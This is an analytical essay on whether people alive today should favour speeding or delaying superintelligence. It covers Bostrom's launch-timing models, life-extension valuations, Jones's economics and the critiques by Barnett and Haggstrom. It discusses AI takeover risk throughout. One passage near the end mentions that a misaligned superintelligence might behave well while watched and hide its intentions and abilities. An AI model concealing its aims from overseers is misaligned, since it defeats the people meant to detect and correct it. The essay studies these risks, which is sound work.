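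But by the same function, a person should accept a coin flip between immediate death and 1,400 years. Many people would probably refuse that too, and if they understood the offer and still refused, the long life must be worth less than twice the ordinary one to them. In Bostrom's function, that would require a γ above 0.8, far outside the range he takes from the studies. Some people might refuse because they fear dying today or have difficulty imagining 1,400 years. Still, the estimates are for lifespans that people can readily imagine, so nobody knows whether the same curve holds over many centuries.

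For lives this long, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. As a check, Bostrom uses a second function, in which the value of extra life approaches a ceiling. He fits it to match the first function's risk aversion at the scale of his main case. With the same settings and undiscounted years, the second function makes the long life worth about seven times the ordinary one, and even an infinitely long life worth hardly any more.

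Bostrom combines the two adjustments by discounting first and then applying diminishing returns to the discounted total. At 3%, discounting reduces the multiple from 35 to 1.8, so the second step only reduces it to 1.5. This may involve some double counting, because people who discount the future will put less value on the later years of a long life, and a study that doesn't adjust for discounting will count this as diminishing returns.

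The table shows the value of each life as a multiple of the value of 40 more years of ordinary life. The last column is for Bostrom's modest case, in which AI adds only 20 years.

| How years count | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, each twice as good | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 35 | 70 | 1.5 |
| Diminishing returns only | 14 | 23 | 1.3 |
| Discounted at 1.5% | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Discounted at 1.5%, with diminishing returns | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
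| Discounted at 3% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Discounted at 3%, with diminishing returns | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Discounted at 5% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Discounted at 5%, with diminishing returns | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

When Bostrom includes all these adjustments, his main settings are a 3% discount rate, diminishing returns and a life twice as good. With these settings, the life that aligned AI offers is 2.6 times as valuable as the ordinary one. Even with the extra quality, this is far below 35, mostly because of time discounting.

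### Why later years might add less

Lewis expects diminishing returns to a longer life because people do what matters most to them first and leave less valuable things for later. All else equal, he thinks the fourth decade of a life adds less value than the third, and the fourth millennium less than the third.

This is plausible for someone with a fixed list of things to do, but people find new things they want to do. Lewis thinks that the early years of life have increasing returns, because childhood is partly an investment in adult goods such as romantic relationships and the appreciation of art. He acknowledges that a much longer life might similarly make new goods possible. Someone with 300 healthy years could take up a science that needs 50 years of study, which hardly anyone would start at 60 today. If there are many goods like this, returns could stay level or even rise for a while.

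The result also depends on when the counting starts. Bostrom's function starts from the present, as if a 35-year-old had not yet had any life, while Lewis prefers to judge a life as a whole. If the same curve starts at birth, diminishing returns also reduce the value of the 35-year-old's ordinary remaining years, so her next 40 years are worth less than the first 40 years of a life. Her long future is then worth about 19 times her ordinary one, compared with 14 on Bostrom's method.

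Lewis uses diminishing returns to argue that life extension is immoral. The universe can support only so many years of life, and he thinks those years do more good if they go to new people. This argument works only if the welfare of possible people counts. Lewis concedes that if only existing people matter, life extension "seems a very good thing".

### Is seventy years enough?

On a view that Bostrom calls the "full cup", it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer than that does not make a person significantly better off. If so, the benefits lost in an AI takeover would be much smaller, because someone of 35 who expects to reach 75 would gain almost nothing from living to 1,435. Aligned AI could still help by preventing earlier deaths and making life better.

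Bostrom replies that people who find this attractive may be confusing old age with what usually comes with it. Many people over 70 today are ill, lonely or in pain, and have lost friends and abilities. They might reasonably want few more years like that, but they might feel differently if they were healthy and vigorous, their friends were still alive, and they had a long future ahead of them.

He also argues that very old people value their lives more than the view predicts, even in present conditions. In the 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most would give up very little time in exchange for excellent health, and the survivors would give up even less a year later. This is good evidence against a cup that fills at 70, since all the patients were at least ten years past that age and in hospital, but much weaker evidence about whether the cup might fill at 300.

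The full-cup view differs from the "fair innings" view, on which younger people have a stronger claim to scarce treatment because older people have already had their share of life. Lewis imagines a fire in which you can save either a sickly 20-year-old or a healthy 80-year-old, each of whom would live ten more years. He would save the 20-year-old. Most people would probably agree, but this judgement about whom to save doesn't imply that the 80-year-old's ten years are worth less to him. In a takeover, young and old would both lose their extra centuries and nobody else would get them, so the fair-innings view gives little reason to ignore the loss.

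Who receives a benefit may matter morally, as well as how large the benefit is. Bostrom compares giving $100 to a poor person or a rich one. The poor person may benefit more, and may also have a stronger claim because he is worse off. Likewise, someone might think that an extra year is just as good for a person who has already lived 500 years as for anyone else, but matters less morally. On that view, the later centuries of a very long life would get less moral weight than their value to the person living them suggests.

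### Boredom

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually become unbearable. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who takes an elixir that keeps her at age 42 for 300 years. Everything that could interest a person like her has already happened. She becomes cold and indifferent, refuses to take the elixir again, and dies. Williams thought that if she had changed enough to find new interests, it would be unclear whether she still had reason to want that later life for herself.

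Lewis mentions this argument but doubts that it would apply soon. He is fairly sure he could stay interested for at least a couple of thousand years. This is one person's guess, and people who already find their lives dull might disagree. But Williams's argument is strongest against an endless life, and 1,400 years is far from endless. The world also changes. Makropulos was bored by three centuries in which she alone stayed young. People with access to rejuvenation would live among others who remembered the same things and were learning the same new ones.

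Boredom would also do limited damage to the argument if people could choose when to die. If everyone tired of life after 300 years, as Makropulos did, and then chose to die, they would still have about 270 more years on average, nearly seven times the ordinary 40. At a 3% discount rate, losing everything after year 300 would make almost no difference. Boredom would do more damage if it set in gradually and people spent centuries living lives only slightly worth living. That would be another reason to expect diminishing returns from extra years, and the returns might diminish faster than Bostrom assumes.

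### Better years

Aligned AI could also make each year better. Bostrom represents this with a quality weight, the value of a year of life after superintelligence relative to a year now. He uses a weight of 2 in his main case and also tries 10. At a 3% discount rate, a weight of 2 raises the value of the long life from 1.8 to 3.6 times that of an ordinary life, and a weight of 10 raises it to 18 times. Doubling the quality of life adds more value than making it 35 times as long, because the improvement starts immediately, while the extra years come late.

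If life after superintelligence had a quality weight of 10, meaning that it was ten times as good as ordinary life, and years didn't otherwise lose value, a person should prefer five years of it to 40 years of ordinary life. With a weight of 2, they should prefer 21 years to 40. Some people in severe pain might make that trade, but most contented people probably wouldn't.

Bostrom's hospital study supports this doubt. A patient who would give up at most one month of a year for excellent health values 12 months in their present condition at least as much as 11 months in excellent health. Excellent health would then make a year at most 9% better. So the evidence that very old people want to keep living is also evidence that better health adds less to the value of a year than outsiders assume. It doesn't rule out a weight of 2, since aligned AI might also offer youth, better relationships or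 a richer mental life, but those larger improvements need their own evidence.

### What unlimited wealth would add

The most familiar promise about advanced AI is that it would make everyone rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies how much risk that would justify. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year people use it, and they have to decide when to stop.

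In his model, how much more a very long life is worth depends on γ, which sets how quickly additional consumption loses value. He uses the same kind of function as Bostrom, but applies it to yearly consumption and adds a constant so that being alive is better than being dead. With γ at 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With γ at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never rise above a fixed ceiling.

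Jones compares the benefit of growth with the value of a year of life. Based on figures American policymakers use, a year is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. As people get richer, they lose more by dying and gain less from further wealth. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of killing everyone, they should stop using it when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

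With γ at 1, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one in three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start with either value of γ.

In a second model, adopting AI exposes people to a one-time risk of extinction but may also help them live longer. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk that the benefits would justify in Jones's model.

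| How fast consumption loses value (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, moving from rapid growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10% a year would be just as good: "We're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates." Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk much more, because longer life and extinction risk are, as he puts it, "in the same units". Both change how many years people can expect to live. Each extra dollar a person spends in a year adds less than the one before, but an extra year of life adds a whole year of new experiences.

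Most of this result comes from discounting. Jones discounts the future at 1%, so cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the value of a life from 50 years (1/0.02) to 66.7 years (1/0.015). A 25% risk of death would cancel that gain. The wealth accounts for the remaining few percentage points. If extra years also lost value at Bostrom's rate, the break-even risk would fall from 25% to about 19%.

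His model also gives a quality weight. With γ at 2 and average American consumption set at 1, a year's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. The average American's well-being is therefore 6, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. That would make each year a sixth better, for a quality weight of about 1.17. For the weight to reach Bostrom's 2, most of the improvement would have to come from something money doesn't buy.

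Poorer people would gain more. Someone who consumes $10,000 a year is at 3 on this scale, so unlimited wealth would make each year 2.3 times as good. But the formula fails for the very poor. It puts anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year below zero, which implies that they would be better off dead. Few of them would agree. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa is well below that level, so we can't use Jones's figures to estimate how much abundance would be worth to many of the people who need it most. Abundance might be worth nearly as much to them as longer life.

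Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly cautious conclusion about wealth. If nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. The result reverses only if well-being can rise without limit. But in their baseline model, AI benefits people only through consumption, so the model leaves out longer lives, the benefit that made the largest difference in Jones's.

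Wealth might also come late. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others. The dangers could come sooner, because a bad actor may have to damage only one link. Anyone who discounts the future should therefore value the prospect of abundance even less.

For people in rich countries, then, most of the benefit comes from longer life. Which years matter most depends on the discount rate. Without discounting, the benefit is mainly the centuries after everyone now alive would ordinarily have died, and it depends on medicine stopping ageing almost completely. At a 3% discount rate, the benefit is mainly staying alive and well through the next hundred years, which is worth less but requires less optimistic assumptions about medicine.

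### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. He values an American life at $10 million, a standard figure in US policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person.

In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of the next ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even with no weight given to future generations. When he varies the assumptions across ten million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is zero in about a third of them, because the risk is very low or money does little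 to reduce it.

The $10 million figure is the value of an ordinary life. At that value, under Jones's formula, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is already 15.8% of GDP. If the life people stand to lose is worth 1.8 times as much, as it is at a 3% discount rate, the best amount rises to about 22%. If it is worth 35 times as much, the best amount is about 51%. Spending only roughly triples because it can remove at most half the risk, and each additional dollar removes less than the one before.

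The lost benefits matter more when the risk is small. With a 0.1% risk and Jones's other baseline assumptions, people should spend nothing to protect an ordinary life or one worth 1.8 times as much, but about 29% of GDP if life is worth 35 times as much.

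## Why the same argument counts against delay

People alive today can miss out on aligned AI because a takeover prevents it or because they die of something else first. About 62 million people die every year. If each of them would have had another 1,400 years with aligned AI, they would lose about 87 billion life-years in total from a one-year delay. In a takeover that killed half of humanity and left the survivors with ordinary lives, people would lose 11,040 billion life-years, about 127 times as many. So if aligned AI would otherwise arrive on time, a year's delay has to cut the chance of such a takeover by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today.

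### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives people 1,400 years on average. Without superintelligence they have 40. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This figure depends almost entirely on the length of the extended life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it extended lifespan to 150, leaving about 110 years to live, the break-even risk would be 64%. A 3% discount rate also lowers the break-even risk, to 44%, because the 1,400-year life is then worth only 1.8 times the ordinary one.

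Bostrom notes that x is the chance of extinction, not of misalignment. Since misaligned AIs might spare many people, he thinks the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be 100%. But a 100% chance would be tolerable only if the AIs extended the lives of at least some survivors. If a takeover were certain, killed half of humanity and left everyone else with ordinary lifespans, launching would cut remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 20.

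Few people want to delay superintelligence forever, so it is more useful to ask how long to wait. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's first timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. If the risk today is p0, the risk after t years is

p(t) = p0 e^(−rt)

where r is the rate of safety progress. For a risk that falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. While people wait, they die at a yearly rate m0, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch the rate drops to m1, or 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the longest lives on average is

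t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. The formula then gives a delay of about eight months (0.67 years). The delay is short because the gain and loss from waiting a year almost cancel. Over the first year, the risk falls from 20% to 18%, which raises survivors' chance of a long life by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them had an 80% chance of a long life, so the average person loses two points. Waiting eight months raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to just under 1,121.

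If the risk starts at 50%, waiting makes much more sense. The first year of delay lowers the risk by five percentage points, while deaths during that year reduce the average chance of benefiting by only about 1.25 points, because the people who die had just a 50% chance of benefiting. The best delay is 9.4 years. By then about a fifth of the people now alive have died, but life expectancy, counting those deaths, is about 910 years, compared with 700 without a delay.

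In both cases people should launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. The formula determines how much risk to accept, and the delay is however long the risk takes to fall to that level. One commenter under Bostrom's paper worried that people who repeated the calculation every year would always decide to wait a little longer. In this model they wouldn't, because the acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk falls.

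Faster safety progress can make the best delay longer or shorter. With a 50% initial risk and progress of only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch immediately. At 50% a year they should wait 3.9 years, and at 90% only 1.7, because the work is soon done. The longest delays come from very high risks that fall slowly. A 95% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 31 years. (The published table has 14.3, an error that a commenter found by recomputing it.)

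### Too many deaths in the model

The short delays depend on the assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which would be 200 million deaths in a population of eight billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the population.

The mismatch arises because he uses a constant death rate. A constant rate can match either how long people have left on average or how many die this year, but not both. If people have an average of 40 years left, the constant rate has to be 2.5%, which puts far too many deaths in the next decade and too few in the decades after that. This error matters a great deal for a decision about whether to wait a few years.

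Using a death rate of 0.78% in the same formula raises the best delay in the 20% case from eight months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.3%. Eleven years is an upper bound for people now alive, because their death rate will rise as they age. A rate that starts at 0.78% and rises by 3.6% a year matches both the present number of deaths and the average of 40 remaining years of life, and it gives a best delay of about eight years.

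| Deaths while people wait | Best delay, 20% initial risk | Best delay, 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (Bostrom) | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 0.78% a year, rising as people age | about 8 years | about 15 years |
| 0.78% a year, constant | about 11 years | about 20 years |

*The last two rows are this report's own arithmetic. In all rows the risk falls by 10% a year and every year of life counts equally.*

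The correction can change whether a long pause is worth it. Suppose a ten-year delay would eliminate a 20% risk. If 2.5% of people died each year, the delay still wouldn't be worth it, because more than a fifth of them would die during the delay. With the more realistic death rate, it would be worth it even if it only reduced the risk from 20% to about 13%.

Other dangers might justify a higher figure, since people who wait for superintelligence are also exposed to wars and engineered pandemics, and Bostrom expects these risks to grow. But these dangers would have to add about 1.7 percentage points a year to bring the total back to 2.5%. That is more than a hundred times the annual extinction risk Lewis assumed, although that cautious figure left out disasters that kill only some people.

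A constant 0.78% death rate can describe the world's population, because new children keep the average low even as each individual gets older. If that rate held and the people alive at each moment decided afresh, they would keep waiting until the eleventh year, whereas today's population would have preferred to stop after eight years. Bostrom describes a similar problem, in which the people in charge are never very old or very sick, and each new group finds reasons to postpone the launch.

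### The later models

Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life and diminishing returns. The table shows how each addition changes the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
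| Life twice as good after a successful launch | no delay | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting at first, because it reduces the value of the future years for which people would be risking their lives. Once life after a successful launch is much better, discounting can favour launching sooner, since impatient people want the better life soon. The death rate also matters less when people discount. With the first two additions, lowering the death rate from 2.5% to 0.78% lengthens the best delay from zero to about 2.3 years in the 20% case, and from 6.7 years to about 11 in the 50% case.

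These models all assume that people can launch superintelligence whenever they like and that safety research progresses at a constant rate. The next model divides the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build a sufficiently capable system, so researchers must work on weaker ones. In the second, the system exists and its developers choose how long to hold it back. Researchers can now test the system itself and use it in their work, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress. He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that.

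The best pauses in the second phase are mostly short. Suppose the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. A risk that starts at 20% today justifies a pause of about nine months once the system exists. One that starts at 50% justifies 1.3 years, and one that starts at 80% justifies 2.2.

If people could also choose how quickly to get through the first phase, the best choice in the model would often be to hurry. With an initial risk of 20% or 50%, it would be best to skip the five years altogether, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

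The recommended pauses are only as reliable as the assumption of a burst of progress. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in the results because the assumed progress slows at those points. If researchers needed three years with the finished system before making their main discoveries, the best pauses would be longer. These models also keep the 2.5% death rate, so they probably understate how long people should wait.

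Two further versions change the conditions during the pause. In the first, ordinary medicine has already reduced the death rate to one in 1,400 a year, and the 80% case would justify a pause of 7.4 years instead of 2.2, or 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. In the second, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, so they test it, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. Testing lengthens the average wait in some scenarios and shortens it in others, but people are always better off than if developers had fixed the launch date in advance. This benefit depends on developers being willing to act on bad results.

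### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter on his paper applied this to a case in which someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years each by killing the other 97% today. The average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have. This would therefore pass the same test as launching superintelligence at a 97% risk, although almost everyone would find the killing monstrous.

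The commenter argued that launching is worse than the massacre, because a failed launch leaves nobody alive, while the 3% who survive the massacre could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the massacre, and since the massacre is unacceptable, so is the launch.

Bostrom replied that the 97% figure was meant to show only when life expectancy goes up, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. Some people also care about inequality in how lives turn out, and random killing produces far more of it.

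The first reply doesn't solve the problem, because the later models also allow large risks. In the first timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. The second reply is stronger. Most people think it is wrong to kill one patient to save five, but not wrong for all six to choose an operation that gives each of them a better chance. But the comparison depends on the patients' consent, so it doesn't apply to people who have a 32% risk imposed on them.

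Waiting also leaves some people worse off, which an average hides. In the 50% case, a fifth of the population dies during the 9.4-year wait so that the others have a better chance. Nobody kills them, which matters to anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting people die. But someone who objects to sacrificing some people for others can't treat waiting as if it sacrificed no one.

### Children, the world and consent

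Another commenter objected that the calculation ignores much of what existing people want, including for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replies that concern for children and other family could favor either a later or an earlier launch. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, and they might accept an earlier one for her sake. He thinks the two roughly cancel. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He says the survival of the world belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he has postponed.

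But people can care whether there are future generations without having a theory about them. One critic asked how a politician would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Most politicians would surely call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answers that governments still behave more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Both points are probably right, and concern for future generations can change the best launch date even if it is much weaker than self-interest.

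A third commenter tested this by modifying the first timing model to assume that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the 20% case, the delay increases from eight months to 11 years, which reduces the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. People can still expect 1,008 years of life. With the more realistic death rate, waiting 11 years instead of the optimal eight years would reduce life expectancy by only about half a percent.

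Haggstrom doubts that the model captures even people's attitudes to their own lives. He expects that the average person would refuse a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. A defender of the model could reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, but Haggstrom calls that paternalism, and an especially bad kind when the attempt to extend their lives could kill everyone.

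Taken literally, though, refusing a 1% risk would mean that someone valued a life of many centuries at most about 1% more than their ordinary one. Few people value extra life so little, since many accept dangerous operations to gain a few years. People who refuse are more likely to do so because the risk falls on everyone they love, or because they don't trust the people who would impose it. Both are good reasons to want a say in the decision, and they support Haggstrom's demand for the consent of most of the world's population, but they don't show that the lost centuries would be worth little. Someone who did think those centuries were worth little would have less reason to hurry, but would also have to conclude that a takeover deprives living people of little more than their ordinary years.

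Haggstrom also objects that the paper lets Bostrom say he has only worked out what one moral view implies, while readers come away thinking that he recommends speed. This could do real damage if it encouraged someone like Amodei, who already believes that AI companies have to press on. Bostrom accepts that people may quote the paper carelessly, but he defends the method by arguing that ethics is complicated and philosophers often have to study one consideration at a time. That is a fair defence of the models, but a weaker one of the paper's statement that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, because the statement leaves out the condition that only existing people count.

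### Who gains from speed

The best launch date varies from person to person. Suppose an 80-year-old has a 6% chance of dying this year, and the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year. Under the first timing model's rule, launching immediately is in her interest if the risk is below about 36%. A 30-year-old might have a 0.1% chance of dying this year, which doubles every eight years. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20%, he should want to wait about 17 years, by which time the risk would be a little over 3% and the 80-year-old would very probably be dead.

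Bostrom argues that sick, poor and unhappy people also have more to gain from speed, because they have less to lose if the launch goes wrong. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and the difference in age only partly makes up for this.

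Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If the old and the poor are worse off and benefit from an early launch, a prioritarian should favour an earlier date than someone who counts everyone's benefits equally.

Old people are less obviously worse off, because an 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom tests whether those past years should count against her by imagining two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose, which would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far, since both would die at the same age without it. Bostrom therefore prefers to compare total lifespans. He thinks that in rich countries, on recent trends, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives of any living age group, because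 today's children will benefit from decades of medical progress. This would again favour speed, but high infant mortality makes the comparison harder in poor countries.

All of this assumes that the people with the most to gain would get the treatments. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires did. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and an extinction risk of about one in 80,000 would cancel the benefit. If a tenth of humanity received 1,400 years and everyone else 40, the break-even risk would still be 77% on average, although nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. A poor person therefore has a strong interest in speed only if she can expect to share in the results, and otherwise in delay or a better agreement about who benefits.

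### Barnett's case for acceleration

Barnett goes further than Bostrom and thinks AI development should speed up. He expects it to bring billions of living people better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. He gives most weight to these near-term effects because he thinks nobody can predict the distant ones. Experts disagree about the effects of a housing policy over 20 years, so he sees no reason to trust claims about the effects of an AI policy over a billion years.

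Barnett also rejects the argument that extinction is so bad that any reduction in its probability outweighs faster progress. That argument applies to an asteroid strike, which might leave the Earth without intelligent life. But AIs that destroyed humanity would still exist, and might build their own civilisation and spread through space. He regards this outcome as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not as the loss of the whole future. Those same people would benefit from AI's medical advances, so he thinks the risk to them has to be weighed against those benefits.

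He adds that the capabilities that would make AI dangerous would also make it useful. If an AI could wipe out humanity with molecular machines more sophisticated than living cells, a similar AI could use them to cure ageing. He doubts that people could get the benefits from safer, specialised tools. More medical research in 1925 wouldn't have led to widespread MRI scanners, because hospitals couldn't have used them without other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. Curing ageing might similarly require progress across the whole economy, which would need general-purpose AI.

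Barnett would accept a year's delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that reduced it by one. He says a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. The number is closer to 620 million at today's death rate, and perhaps 700 million once the ageing of the population is included, but his verdict is the same with either figure. His verdict also agrees with the calculations above, so he and many supporters of a pause could accept the same trade-off between delay and risk, though they disagree about the facts.

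He thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. If the risk were 2%, a year's delay would have to remove about a third of it to be worthwhile for people alive today. He doubts that delay could achieve anything close to this, because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He believes AI is following the same path, since models have become better at doing what users want, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is a deception.

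The comparison with planes is right about ordinary faults. But when a plane crashed, investigators could study the wreckage and other planes kept flying, whereas a successful takeover might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence if an AI knows when people are watching. Haggstrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its intentions and abilities, and that researchers have found early signs of the necessary situational awareness in existing systems. If safety comes from experience with deployed systems, very fast progress is a problem even on Barnett's view, because developers would have less time to learn from each system before releasing a more powerful one.

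Finally, he argues that caution has its own downsides. He can't think of a case where society was clearly right to slow down a technology this important, and he doubts that Britain would have done better to industrialise more cautiously. Restrictions also require coercion, and his default is that people should be free to innovate. However, the Industrial Revolution was never likely to kill everyone, so its success is weak evidence about how to handle a technology that might.

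### What a delay has to achieve

All of these disputes depend on how much safer a year of waiting would make AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured this. In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research to make its AI more capable, and safety research. A regulator wants to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the total delay, but must write the rules before learning how productive safety research is.

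The model's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In its example, there is a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development runs at full speed, taking 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. In the scenario that Gan fits to the group's judgements, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger from a given system every 2.9 months, a fall of about 94% a year, compared with 10% in the examples above.

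A short delay can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's policies, a company works only on safety at first, then follows the original development path up to a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that starts a year late can do the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest to continue its safety work. Even if safety research is only about two-thirds to three-quarters as productive as in the fitted scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

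In this scenario, a year's delay would be well worth it for people alive today, because it more than triples their chance of surviving the new era and lowers their chance of reaching it by less than 1%. But if safety research were much less productive, keeping the danger within the same limit could require years of delay, and the deaths during those years would start to count against waiting.

Some safety work can be done without delaying aligned AI. A company could move computing power from its customers to safety research and leave its other research unchanged, which is one of the rules Gan studies. Governments could also pay for more safety researchers while development continued. Even the 80-year-old who wants an immediate launch should therefore welcome this work.

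The risk reduction needed to justify a delay depends on how much takeover risk remains. With a 20% risk and a realistic death rate, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year usually removes less of it, while the population ages and more people die. Waiting eventually stops being worthwhile, even though the remaining risk may be well above zero.

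A real pause might also fail to deliver the safety people expected, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a dangerous leap when the pause ended. If the pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to support another when it was needed. Critics reply that several of these problems would come from a badly enforced pause rather than from one that worked. That is true, but someone deciding whether to support a pause has to consider the kind governments are likely to produce.

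Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new system of enforcement, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But the lead may be only a few months, so a longer pause would probably need an agreement between governments, which Bostrom worries could become permanent. Even if the pause ended after 80 years, people alive today would lose nearly everything they stood to gain, because most of them would already be dead.

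## How much of the distance to longtermism remains

A longtermist would accept even an 80-year pause if it made a takeover slightly less likely. Counting the long lives that people alive today could lose brings the person-affecting view closer to longtermism on how bad a takeover would be, but it also gives those people a reason to hurry that longtermists hardly share.

### Total stakes

People alive today have the equivalent of about 4 billion 80-year lives left between them without life extension, and 140 billion with it. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have ever lived, so people alive today could lose more years of life than everyone in history has had.

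Longtermist totals are still far larger. In 2003 Bostrom supposed that ten billion people could live around an average star, which would allow the local supercluster of galaxies to hold 10^23 people. That is 13.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than 4 × 10^9, and life extension closes only about 1.5 of them. The comparison also understates the gap, because 10^23 is the number of people who could exist at one time, and the total over billions of years would be much larger.

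In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give a main estimate of 10^24 future lives, including any digital descendants with at least comparable moral status. They also give two smaller estimates for readers who distrust numbers that large. The low estimate, 10^18, is the expected number of lives if people have a one in a billion chance of settling the solar system and no chance of anything grander. The restricted estimate, 10^14, excludes space settlement and digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives the restricted estimate from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years on Earth, with ten billion lives per century.

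| Future lives | Multiple of what the living have without life extension | Multiple with 1,400 years each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (restricted) | 25,000 | 700 |
| 10^18 (low) | 250 million | 7 million |
| 10^23 (Bostrom) | 25 trillion | 700 billion |
| 10^24 (main) | 250 trillion | 7 trillion |

Even on the restricted estimate, a longtermist has 700 times as much to lose. I would trust that row more than the others, because the larger totals depend on remote possibilities. Newberry's scenarios range from 10^14 to 10^45 lives, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that even a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the expected total. Someone who ignores chances that small will get a much lower total.

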